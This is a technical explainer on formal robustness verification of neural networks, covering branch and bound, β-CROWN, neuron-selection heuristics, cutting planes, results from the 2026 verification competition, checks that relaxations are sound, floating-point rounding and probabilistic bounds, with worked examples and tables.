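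Chiu and colleagues (November 2026) identify two weaknesses in SDP-CROWN. Multiplying by a weight matrix usually tilts an ellipsoid, so SDP-CROWN has to enclose the tilted ellipsoid in a larger, untilted one. If the tilted ellipsoid is long and thin, most of the larger one lies outside it. SDP-CROWN also takes its slopes from α-CROWN's formulas and improves only the constant term, which can be too restrictive if the ellipsoid is not centered at the origin.

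Chiu and colleagues' new method, affine-image propagation, keeps the tilted ellipsoid and optimizes the slopes freely. Doing this exactly would require checking a condition on a large, dense matrix at every step. They replace it with a stricter condition that takes much less computation to check, because it only compares sums of the entries in each row. The bounds remain sound but are somewhat looser. In convolutional layers, most of the entries are 0, which reduces the computation further.

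They tested the method on five networks trained without limits on their Lipschitz constants, using the tilted ellipsoid only in the first layer. The table gives the percentage of images proved robust. "Best earlier" is the highest result among the existing methods they ran, including some that split the problem into cases. The last column gives the percentage of images on which an attack failed.

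| Dataset and training | Radius | α-CROWN | Best earlier | Affine-image | With case splits | Attack failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.15 | 3 | 42 | 69 | 86.5 | 98 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.25 | 0 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8/255 | 5 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 61.5 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 32/255 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 39.5 | 49 | 63.5 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (second network) | 32/255 | 0.5 | 14.5 | 37.5 | 42 | 53 |

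The new method improved on the best earlier result by 17 to 57.5 percentage points without case splits, and by 27 to 63.5 with them. Without case splits, it took 4 to 25 seconds per image on these networks, compared with 7 to 8 for SDP-CROWN. Nine other networks were trained in a way that did keep their Lipschitz constants small. On those, SDP-CROWN was already close to the limit set by the attacks, and the new method without case splits added 2 to 11.5 points. All these tests used balls as input regions, so they don't show that the method would help as much on boxes.

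## Splitting an unfixed neuron into two fixed cases

A case split divides the input region in two by the sign of one unfixed neuron's pre-activation x. Every input gives either x ≥ 0 or x ≤ 0, so a verifier that proves the property in both cases has proved it for the whole region. In each case, that neuron is exactly linear and needs no relaxation.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound repeats the split wherever the proof fails:

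1. Compute a lower bound on the output for the whole problem. If it is above 0, stop.
2. Otherwise choose an unfixed neuron and create a subproblem for each of its phases.
3. Bound both subproblems and discard any whose bound is above 0.
4. Pick a remaining subproblem, split another neuron in it, and continue until no subproblem remains or time runs out.

The lowest bound among the final subproblems, including the discarded ones, is a sound bound for the whole region. A verifier that runs out of time can therefore still report a better bound than it started with.

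For piecewise-linear networks this search is complete. If k neurons are unfixed, at most k splits along any path fix every phase, and a linear program then finds the subproblem's exact minimum. If that minimum is 0 or less, the input that produces it is a real counterexample, because no relaxation is left. However, Shmuel and Katz note that the search tree can grow exponentially with the number of activation neurons. The example network has four unfixed neurons, so it has at most 16 final cases.

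Tight relaxations keep the tree small, because a subproblem whose lower bound is above 0 needs no further splitting. If 50 neurons are unfixed at the start and the lower bound is above 0 after 10 of them have been split, that bound covers all 2^40 (about a trillion) phase combinations of the other 40.

### Four possible splits of the example network

DeepPoly's lower bound for the example network was −0.15. The table shows how this bound changes when the verifier splits one neuron and keeps the intervals of all the others.

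| Neuron split | Bound for x ≥ 0 | Bound for x ≤ 0 | Proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A₃ | −0.15 | −0.15 | Fails |
| C₂ | −0.15 | 19.1 | Fails |
| C₁ | 0.1 | 5.1 | Succeeds |
| A₂, slope 0 for A₃ | 1.6 | −0.15 | Fails |
| A₂, slopes −9/11 and 9/11 for A₃ | 9.475 | 7.725 | Succeeds |

**A₃.** With the chords for C₁ and C₂, the exact line for A₁ and the upper line 5 for A₂, the bound is

y ≥ 0.875v₁ + 0.725 + 9.625A₃.

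The split replaces A₃ with v₂ on the upper half of the square and with −v₂ on the lower half. Both halves contain the point v₁ = −1, v₂ = 0, where A₃ is 0 and the bound is −0.15. The lower line used before the split was already exact at this point, so the split does not improve the bound.

**C₂.** If C₂ is active, it equals c₂, and only C₁ still needs its chord:

y ≥ 26.1 − (7/8)(c₁ + 1) − 3c₂ = 19.225 + 2.125A₁ − 3.875A₂ + 15.875A₃.

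At A₁ = 0, A₂ = 5 and A₃ = 0 this is −0.15 again, because c₂ is 7 there, the end of its interval, where the chord was already exact. If C₂ is inactive, it contributes nothing, and y is at least 26.1 − 7 = 19.1.

**C₁.** At the same point c₁ is 5, where the chord is 0.25 too high, so this split does help. If C₁ is active,

y ≥ 26.1 − c₁ − (7/4)(c₂ + 5) = 13.85 + 0.75A₁ − 2.75A₂ + 9.75A₃,

which is at least 0.1. If C₁ is inactive,

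y ≥ 26.1 − (7/4)(c₂ + 5) = 13.85 + 1.75A₁ − 1.75A₂ + 8.75A₃,

which is at least 5.1. Both bounds are positive, so y is positive on the whole square.

**A₂.** Here the formula keeps the chords for C₁ and C₂, and A₂ becomes 2v₁ − 3v₂ or its negative:

- For a₂ ≥ 0, y ≥ 13.85 − 4.375v₁ + 7.875v₂ + 9.625A₃.
- For a₂ ≤ 0, y ≥ 13.85 + 6.125v₁ − 7.875v₂ + 9.625A₃.

With the lower line 0 for A₃, the first formula (a₂ ≥ 0) has minimum 1.6, at (1, −1), and the second (a₂ ≤ 0) has minimum −0.15, at (−1, 1). A lower line αv₂ for A₃ can raise both minima by cancelling the v₂ term. Since 9.625 · 9/11 = 7.875, the term cancels with α = −9/11 in the first formula and α = 9/11 in the second. The first formula then becomes 13.85 − 4.375v₁, which is at least 9.475, and the second becomes 13.85 + 6.125v₁, which is at least 7.725.

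A split therefore changes which slope is best. Before the split, the upper line for A₂ was constant, so there was no v₂ term to cancel, and any nonzero slope for A₃ made the bound worse. After the split, 0 is a poor choice, and the two cases need opposite slopes. If a verifier reuses the old slopes, splitting A₂ will appear not to work, even though it is by far the best of the four splits. With the right slopes, this one split gives a bound of 7.725, which is as high as if both absolute values were exact, so it recovers everything lost in the first layer.

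Updating the other neurons' intervals after a split matters too. On the half of the square where v₂ ≥ 0, a₂ ranges only over [−5, 2], and on the other half over [−2, 5]. With the chords for these intervals in place of the constant 5, splitting A₃ gives 3.225 and 4.975, so even the apparently useless split proves the property. But recalculating every interval in every subproblem takes a lot of computation. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, update only the interval of the neuron they split.

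### Using the split condition itself

Each case of a split gives an exact line for the activation and a condition, x ≥ 0 or x ≤ 0, that excludes part of the input region. A linear program can include the condition as a constraint, but ordinary back-substitution does not use it and takes the worst case over the whole region.

*Beta-CROWN* adds each case's condition on x to the bound through a multiplier β ≥ 0. When x ≤ 0, βx is never positive, so any lower bound on y + βx is also a lower bound on y. When x ≥ 0, the method subtracts βx instead. The extra term only changes the coefficient of x during back-substitution, so it adds almost no computation.

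The inactive case of C₁ shows the effect. Its bound of 5.1 comes from the point A₁ = 0, A₂ = 5, A₃ = 0, where c₁ is 5, although this case assumes c₁ ≤ 0. Adding 1.75c₁ = 1.75(A₁ + A₂ − A₃) to the formula gives

y ≥ 13.85 + 3.5A₁ + 7A₃,

which is at least 13.85. The active case of C₂ gets no such help, because its worst point has c₂ = 7 and satisfies the condition already.

Every β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, so β-CROWN optimizes the multipliers and the slopes together by gradient steps. With the best values of both, its bound equals that of the linear program with the same intervals and split conditions.

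Without the multipliers, branch and bound with back-substitution isn't complete. Suppose the verifier has split all four neurons of the example and reaches the case where every pre-activation is at least 0. Then y = 22.1 − 6v₁ + 28v₂ exactly, but the minimum of this formula over the square is −11.9, at v₁ = 1 and v₂ = −1. That point violates v₂ ≥ 0, but no unfixed neuron is left to split, so the verifier can't improve the bound. Subtracting 28v₂ leaves 22.1 − 6v₁, whose minimum of 16.1 is the true minimum for this case.

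Multipliers also expose cases that no input can produce. Take a₂ ≤ 0, v₂ ≥ 0 and c₁ ≤ 0. In this case A₂ = 3v₂ − 2v₁, so c₁ = 1 − v₁ + 2v₂, and

c₁ + a₂/2 − v₂/2 = 1.

None of the three terms on the left can be positive under the assumptions, so their sum cannot be 1 and the case is empty. The optimizer can add K times the left side to raise the lower bound by K, however large K is. The bound soon passes 0, and the verifier discards the case.

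*Beta-CROWN* compares several verifiers on 100 problems for each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers. The table gives average times in seconds and, in brackets, the share of problems that reached the one-hour limit. BaBSR and FSB are rules for choosing which neuron to split.

| Verifier | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear programs, BaBSR | 2,368 (36%) | 2,871 (49%) | 2,751 (39%) |
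| Optimized slopes, no multipliers | 695 (17%) | 496 (9%) | 106 (1%) |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 (6%) | 118 (3%) | 6.1 (0%) |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 (3%) | 78 (2%) | 5.7 (0%) |

The first two rows come from earlier publications, so differences in hardware may explain part of the gap.

Splitting also proved more images robust than joint constraints did. On a small convolutional MNIST classifier, the multi-neuron method PRIMA proved 59.8% of 1,000 images robust, taking 42 seconds per image. β-CROWN, which splits neurons, proved 72.7% at 7 seconds per image, and an attack showed that no sound method could exceed 73.2%. On a fully connected classifier with eight layers of 200 neurons, PRIMA proved 62.4% and β-CROWN 73.5%, both well below the limit of 91.1%.

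### Choosing the neuron to split

A bad choice doubles the work without improving the bound, and the extra cases multiply in a deep search. In the example network, C₂ has the widest interval, so a rule that always splits the widest would start with it. It would then have to split C₁ when C₂ is active, and finish with three cases instead of the two that come from splitting C₁ alone.

Testing every candidate would take two bound calculations per unfixed neuron at every step, so verifiers estimate which split is best. BaBSR quickly estimates how much each split would improve the bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. FSB runs bound propagation on BaBSR's best few candidates and picks the one that improves the bound most. In the experiments above, FSB lowered the average number of subproblems from about 510,000 to 208,000 on the base network and from 205 to 41 on the deep one.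 It saved hardly any time on the deep network, presumably because each choice took longer.

According to Shi and colleagues, BaBSR stops propagating just before the neuron in question and drops the remaining linear terms. Their own rule, BBPS, keeps those terms. The first analysis of the network produces linear bounds on each hidden neuron in terms of the inputs. BBPS stores these bounds and substitutes them directly, skipping the layers in between.

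In the example, the stored upper bounds are v₁ + 6 for c₁ and 6 − v₁ for c₂. For the active case of C₁, the shortcut gives

26.1 − (v₁ + 6) − (7/4)(11 − v₁) = 0.85 + 0.75v₁,

which is at least 0.1, the same as the full calculation. In general the shortcut is looser, because terms from different neurons can no longer cancel in the skipped layers.

The quality of such estimates, like that of the A₂ calculation above, depends on the slopes used. With slope 0 for A₃, the worse case of the A₂ split has a score of −0.15, while that of the C₁ split has a score of 0.1. A rule that compares worse cases would therefore pick C₁ over A₂, the split that reaches 7.725.

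### Activation functions with curves

Splitting a sigmoid or sine tightens its relaxation but doesn't make the function linear on either side, so the completeness argument no longer applies. These functions also have no natural splitting point. For a ReLU, the only sensible point is 0. Splitting the interval [−1, 7] at its midpoint, 3, would leave the neuron unfixed on [−1, 3], with half the original area between its bounding lines.

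GenBaB, the framework that Shi and colleagues built around BBPS, chooses the split point p that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines on [l, p] and [p, u]. It computes split points in advance for a grid of intervals and stores them in a table, a step that took between 49 and 761 seconds per model. During verification, it uses the split point stored for the nearest interval. If one neuron feeds several nonlinear operations, as happens in some recurrent networks, a single split tightens the relaxations of all of them, so GenBaB minimizes the sum of their areas.

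The next table shows how many of each network's 100 CIFAR-10 images were proved robust within 300 seconds. Shi and colleagues had removed images that CROWN could already verify and images on which an attack succeeded.

| Activation and network | No splits | Midpoint, adapted BaBSR | Midpoint, BBPS | Chosen point, BBPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sine, 4 × 100 | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| GELU, 4 × 100 | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |
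| Sigmoid, 4 × 100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Tanh, 6 × 100 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

In most of these rows, the choice of neuron clearly matters more than the choice of point. But splitting does not always help when the bounds are very loose. On a nine-layer sigmoid network for MNIST, GenBaB proved 62 images robust both with and without splitting.

GenBaB adds less over splitting only ReLUs when networks mix ReLUs with other operations. For one small vision transformer, it raised the count from 1 to 49, but splitting only the ReLUs already reached 47. On a benchmark about operating plans for power plants, 22 properties had no known counterexample. The bounds alone verified 16 of them, splitting only ReLUs verified 21, and GenBaB verified all 22.

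### Learning from finished cases

Ordinary branch and bound forgets a subproblem once it has proved it. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, turn each finished subproblem into a linear inequality, or cut, that helps with the others. Their method, BICCOS, gives every unfixed ReLU a variable z that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive, with values in between allowed in the relaxation. If the verifier has proved the case where neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive, any counterexample must have at least one of them active, so

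z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1.

In general, if the finished case assumed that the neurons in a set P are active and those in a set N are inactive, the cut is

(the sum of z over P) − (the sum of z over N) ≤ |P| − 1,

where |P| is the number of neurons in P. The cut may exclude real behavior of the network, but only behavior that the verifier has already shown to be safe.

Cuts with fewer neurons exclude more combinations of cases. Suppose a verifier splits C₂ in the example network, then splits C₁ in the case where C₂ is active, and proves the subproblem where C₁ is inactive. The resulting cut is z₂ − z₁ ≤ 0. But the bound of 5.1 for an inactive C₁ never used the assumption that C₂ is active. The verifier can drop that assumption and get the stronger cut z₁ ≥ 1, which lets it treat C₁ as active everywhere. BICCOS scores the influence of each assumption to find those it can drop. It also searches many shallow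 trees for cuts before the main search begins.

An earlier method, GCP-CROWN, took its cuts from a mixed-integer solver, which may not find any within the time limit for a large network. Zhou and colleagues report that BICCOS generates hundreds of useful cuts and works on the competition's CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers, where the solver's cuts don't scale. Ladner and colleagues report that these networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters.

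### How current verifiers combine splits and relaxations

As in 2025, the best tools in the 2026 competition used branch and bound with linear bound propagation on graphics processors. The table describes six of the thirteen entries. The maximum score in the regular track was 2,400.

| Tool | Place | Score | Relaxation | Splits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,344.0 | Linear bounds with optimized slopes, multipliers and cuts | Neurons or inputs |
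| Vibecheck | 2 | 2,278.6 | Linear bounds with optimized slopes, zonotopes and other sets | Branch and bound on a graphics processor |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,813.6 | Zonotopes | Inputs for small problems, ReLUs for larger networks |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,725.5 | Abstractions of the network, linear programs | Phases, with clauses learned from conflicts |
| CORA | 6 | 1,055.5 | Zonotopes | Inputs and neurons together |
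| SuperSimple | 9 | 665.3 | CROWN, then α-CROWN | None |

α,β-CROWN includes β-CROWN, GenBaB and BICCOS, and switches to mixed-integer programming for some smaller networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, name Clip-and-Verify, the region-shrinking method, as its main addition that year. On networks that prove a controller stable, its developers report that it reduced both the problem size and the total running time by more than half. Vibecheck is new. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, and it solved 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than the winner.

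SuperSimple's results give a rough idea of how well relaxation works without splits. SuperSimple looks for a counterexample with a standard attack and, if that fails, tries to prove the property with bounds alone. It found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, compared with 1,182 and 1,982 for the winner, α,β-CROWN. Splitting probably accounts for much of the difference in proofs, but not all of it, because SuperSimple also ran without a GPU and has results for only 17 benchmarks, while α,β-CROWN has results for 24.

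Even the winning combination can run out of time, because the tree of cases can grow exponentially. Ladner and colleagues report a new benchmark of 60,000 robustness problems on six image classifiers that had undergone certified training, which is meant to make robustness provable. With 1,000 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of them, or 5%. On one wide CIFAR-10 network, it failed to finish 14%.

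## Checking that a relaxation is sound

Every proof in the preceding sections depends on sound lines. If an upper line passes below the activation function somewhere on [l, u], the verifier may "prove" a false property without any sign of an error. For ReLU and absolute-value units, five comparisons are enough to check a proposed pair of lines.

### The five comparisons

Let f be the activation function of an unfixed neuron, either ReLU or Abs. The lines are sound on [l, u] exactly when

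- the upper line is at least f at l and at u, and
- the lower line is at most f at l, at 0 and at u.

These points are enough because f is linear from l to 0 and from 0 to u. The gap between f and a line is then also linear on each part, so its smallest value occurs at l, 0 or u. The upper line doesn't need to be checked at 0 because f is convex.

The lower line needs to be checked at 0 as well as at the endpoints. On [−1, 7], the ReLU's chord equals the ReLU at both endpoints, so it would pass a check of the endpoints alone, even though it is 0.875 above the ReLU at 0.

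For other piecewise-linear functions, the test has to include every bend inside the interval. If the function is not convex, as with the hard tanh, the test must also compare the upper line with the function at those bends.

The test can also prove that a formula is sound for all intervals if l and u are kept as variables. For example, the Abs chord equals |x| at both endpoints (−l at x = l and u at x = u), so it passes whenever l < 0 < u.

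### Two formulas that fail

Two upper bounds from Shmuel and Katz's paper, both mentioned earlier, fail this test: the ReLU chord with the denominator u + l and the flat line max(l, u) for Abs. The table compares them with the sound forms on [−3, 1]:

| | x = −3 | x = 0 | x = 1 | Sound? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU(x) | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| Chord with u + l | 0 | −1.5 | −2 | No |
| Chord with u − l | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | Yes |
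| Abs(x) | 3 | 0 | 1 | |
| max(l, u) | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| max(−l, u) | 3 | 3 | 3 | Yes |

A verifier that used the faulty forms could produce false proofs. For example, if an input v ranges over [−3, 1], the output 0.5 − ReLU(v) falls to −0.5 at v = 1. The faulty chord gives the lower bound 0.5 + (v + 3)/2, which is at least 0.5, so the verifier would report that the output is always positive. Similarly, 2 − |v| falls to −1 on the same interval, but the faulty flat line gives a lower bound of 1.

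On many intervals, neither error causes a false proof. For an unfixed neuron, max(l, u) equals u, which is correct whenever u ≥ −l. The faulty chord is also sound when u > −l, but it is too steep. On [−1, 7], it reaches 9.33 at x = 7, where the ReLU is 7. Tests that used only intervals like this one would show loose bounds but no unsound ones, so a good test set also includes intervals that extend further below 0 than above it.

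The paper's worked numbers are sound. With the faulty chords, DeepPoly's lower bound for the example network would be −106.9 instead of −0.15. The example's two unfixed absolute-value units have symmetric intervals, where max(l, u) equals max(−l, u). The errors therefore look like typesetting or file-conversion mistakes rather than flaws in the method.

### A machine-checked proof for ReLU

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a theorem only after checking every step of its proof. LeanCert's *Verified DeepPoly ReLU Relaxation*, a module written in Lean, contains a soundness theorem stating that max(0, x) lies between the lower and upper lines it computes whenever l ≤ x ≤ u. If the phase is fixed, both lines equal max(0, x) on the interval. Otherwise, the lower line is 0 and the upper line is the chord. Two of the supporting lemmas match the endpoint comparisons above, showing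 that the chord equals 0 at x = l and u at x = u.

The theorem covers only values inside the given interval, so it does not apply to any values that an earlier step wrongly excluded. For an unfixed neuron, it covers only the lower line 0, so a verifier that optimizes α needs a further proof for slopes between 0 and 1. It also does not guarantee that a separate program, written in another language, implements the formulas correctly.

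LeanCert's module does not cover absolute values, but substituting its two lines for an unfixed ReLU into the identity |x| = 2·ReLU(x) − x gives the chord for Abs and the lower line −x.

### Proving a verifier's rules automatically

Writing such proofs by hand takes time and expertise, and a verifier needs one for every operation it supports. *ConstraintFlow* (Avaljot Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) introduced a small language for describing a verifier's rules in tens of lines of code instead of thousands. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Avaljot Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) then added ProveSound, a program that tries to prove those rules sound.

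ProveSound checks each rule with an SMT solver, which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold together. It assumes that the bounds on earlier neurons are correct and uses the solver to check whether the new bounds could still be wrong. For the faulty chord, the solver would look for numbers that satisfy l < 0 < u, l ≤ x ≤ u and max(0, x) > u(x − l)/(u + l). The solution l = −3, u = 1, x = 1 shows that the chord rule is unsound. If the solver proves that no solution exists for a rule, that rule is sound for every interval.

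Back-substitution is harder to check because the number of steps depends on the network. The programmer therefore supplies an invariant, a condition that should hold after every step. For a lower bound, the invariant is that the current formula never exceeds the neuron's value. ProveSound checks that the invariant holds at the start and that each replacement made by the sign rule preserves it. If both checks pass, the invariant holds after any number of steps.

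The proofs therefore cover networks with any number of layers, but the programmer must set a maximum layer size. Singh, Sarita and colleagues tested sizes up to 8,192 neurons. They report that in all their experiments ProveSound either proved the rules sound or detected the error. The experiments included DeepPoly, CROWN, new rules for Abs, and versions with randomly inserted bugs. They left out the sigmoid and tanh, for which the problem given to the solver may be undecidable. The proofs assume exact arithmetic and cover only the rules as written in the new language, so an existing library such as auto_LiRPA could still contain a bug.

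### Recomputing the bounds

Another approach is to check each result instead of the verifier that produced it. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, describe a framework for defining, running and verifying networks in Lean. An external verifier, such as α,β-CROWN, searches for a proof and exports a certificate. For each neuron, the certificate contains an interval and linear bounds. For ReLUs, it also gives the lower slopes and, optionally, a phase label: 1 for active, −1 for inactive and 0 for unfixed. (The paper calls this label β, but it is not the multiplier from β-CROWN.)

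A checker written in Lean then recomputes the bounds neuron by neuron. It rounds the claimed bounds and its own to the same grid, and rejects the certificate if they differ. It also checks the labels against the intervals. A neuron labeled active must have l ≥ 0, and one labeled inactive must have u ≤ 0. For example, the checker rejects the label "active" for a ReLU on [−0.01, 7]. With that label, the verifier would have used x as the upper line, which is −0.01 at the left end, where the ReLU is 0.

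The checker does not need to trust the external verifier, but the result still depends on several other parts of the system:

| Part | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Interval arithmetic through a whole network | Proved for supported operations |
| Linear relaxations | Proved for some operations |
| The bounds in a particular certificate | Recomputed by the checker |
| Translation of the network into the checker's format | Proved for a limited class of programs |
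| Agreement between the arithmetic model and real hardware | Assumed |

An accepted certificate therefore proves a property of the network as defined in Lean, if the proofs cover all the network's operations. In a test on 30 problems from an MNIST benchmark, the checker also used ordinary 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, which Lean can run but cannot prove properties of, so those results are independent recalculations rather than complete formal proofs.

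In this test, George and colleagues' Lean version of CROWN proved 6 of the 30 properties in 22.6 seconds, and interval arithmetic proved none. An external α-CROWN program found bounds strong enough to prove 13 in about 8 seconds, but these bounds count as checked only after Lean replays them. In another test, which used a linear classifier and so had no activation functions to relax, the checker confirmed robustness for 318 of 360 digit images, taking an average of 0.032 milliseconds per image.

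### Rounding errors

A sound formula can still give an unsound line when a computer rounds the numbers in it. The rounding errors come from the weighted sums and from the division used to compute the chord. ReLU and Abs cause no rounding errors, because they only copy a number, change its sign or return 0.

On [−1, 0.5], for example, the ReLU's chord is x/3 + 1/3. Rounded to three decimals, it becomes 0.333x + 0.333. At x = 0.5, this is 0.4995, which is less than the ReLU's value of 0.5. The same error occurs on a smaller scale in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, where 1/3 is stored as a slightly smaller number and the line is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ too low.

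Rounding up only the slope does not solve the problem, because 0.334x + 0.333 is −0.001 at x = −1, where the ReLU is 0. It is safer to keep the rounded slope and raise the constant until the line is at or above the ReLU at both endpoints. With a slope of 0.333, the constant must be at least 0.3335, so the verifier rounds it up to 0.334.

Rounding can also cause a verifier to fix a ReLU's phase incorrectly. Suppose one layer adds 100,000,000 to an input v in [−1, 1] and the next layer subtracts it, so a ReLU's exact pre-activation is v. Near 100,000,000, neighboring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so both −1 + 100,000,000 and 1 + 100,000,000 round to 100,000,000. Ordinary interval arithmetic then computes the pre-activation interval as [0, 0]. The verifier would treat the neuron as inactive, although its true output can be as high as 1.

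The standard remedy is outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In this example, it gives the sum the interval [99,999,992, 100,000,008] and the ReLU's pre-activation the interval [−8, 8]. The second interval is much too wide, but it contains [−1, 1] and leaves the phase unfixed. For linear bounds, the verifier also has to account for rounding in every coefficient during back-substitution, which it can do by adjusting the constant term, as with the chord.

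Outward rounding makes the verifier's calculation sound for the network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed network also rounds. If it computes the sums above in 32-bit arithmetic and in the same order, its ReLU outputs 0 for every v. A correct proof that the real-valued function outputs 1 at v = 1 would therefore not hold for the running program.

George and colleagues cite several papers that found that numerical errors can make verification unsound in practice. In 2020, Jia and Rinard exploited such errors to refute robustness claims about verified networks. In 2025, Szász and colleagues argued that a verifier that is sound for real-valued networks is not necessarily sound for deployed ones. George and colleagues' own tests include an addition that outward rounding encloses correctly but ordinary 32-bit arithmetic does not.

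To reason about such cases, TorchLean includes a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic. George and colleagues proved that each basic operation in the model gives the exact result rounded to 32 bits, as long as no number overflows or becomes undefined. The model is much slower than ordinary Python, taking about 1,212 seconds instead of 0.015 for one step in the search for a provably stable controller. A proof about the model applies to a particular processor only if the two agree. They may disagree if, for example, the processor adds numbers in a different order, rounds once after a combined multiplication and addition, or replaces tiny numbers with 0.

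### Intervals from random samples

Marzari and colleagues give up certainty to get tighter intervals. Their method, PT-LiRPA, runs random inputs from the region through the network and records the lowest and highest pre-activation of each neuron. It uses these values as l and u, then propagates linear bounds as usual. The sampled interval cannot extend beyond the true range and usually falls short of it, so the resulting lines may be unsound.

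Their worked example is the two-layer network mentioned earlier, whose exact output range is about [−33, 18.9]. The table shows how the hidden intervals affect the lower bound on the output. The second column gives the interval of the first neuron in the second layer:

| Source of the hidden intervals | Interval | Lower bound on the output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval arithmetic | [−36, 28] | −42 |
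| 10,000 random inputs | about [−35.97, 21.9] | −34.4 |
| Random inputs plus a safety margin | about [−36.2, 22.3] | −34.9 |
| True range | [−36, 22] | −34.6 |

Without the margin, the sampled interval misses the highest values of this neuron. The chord based on that interval is only about 21.94 at x = 22, so it is unsound. The output bound of −34.4 still happens to be correct, because the output never falls below about −33.

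Marzari and colleagues prove two kinds of guarantee. The one without the margin is that, with a chosen probability, the bound holds for at least a chosen fraction of the region. By their formula, 4,603 samples give 99% confidence that one neuron's interval covers at least 99.9% of the inputs. However, this is the standard number for one end of an interval, and covering both ends takes 6,636. More neurons require more samples. The researchers describe 10,000 samples as enough for 99% confidence in their example, but their formula for several neurons gives about 24,000 for each of the four hidden neurons.

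This guarantee allows violations in the remaining 0.1% of the region, which is a serious weakness if an attacker can choose the input. Random samples are also unlikely to come near the extremes when there are many inputs. Suppose a neuron adds 784 inputs, each between −1 and 1. Its true range is [−784, 784], but 10,000 random samples would typically produce sums only between about −62 and 62. A verifier can calculate this range exactly, but the same problem can occur deeper in a network, where it can't calculate the range exactly.

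The second guarantee covers every input in the region. To obtain it, the method widens each interval by a margin estimated from the most extreme samples, using extreme value theory, the statistics of minima and maxima. If each end of an interval is wrong with probability at most p, the intervals for m neurons are all correct with probability at least 1 − 2mp. For 1,000 neurons and 99% confidence, p must be at most 0.000005, and a smaller p requires a wider margin.

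The margin also relies on an assumption about how the neuron's values are distributed near their extremes. Marzari and colleagues argue that this holds for smooth activation functions. For ReLU networks, they propose splitting all the ReLUs first, but the network is then linear in each case and needs no relaxation.

In experiments by Marzari and colleagues, PT-LiRPA certified, with at least 99% confidence, values of ε up to 3.31 times as large as one earlier probabilistic method did and up to 2.26 times as large as another did. The improvement over verifiers that cover the worst case, such as α-CROWN and β-CROWN, was up to 3.62 times, but those verifiers give a stronger guarantee. Marzari and colleagues present PT-LiRPA as a complement to such verifiers, for problems on which the verifiers reach no conclusion.
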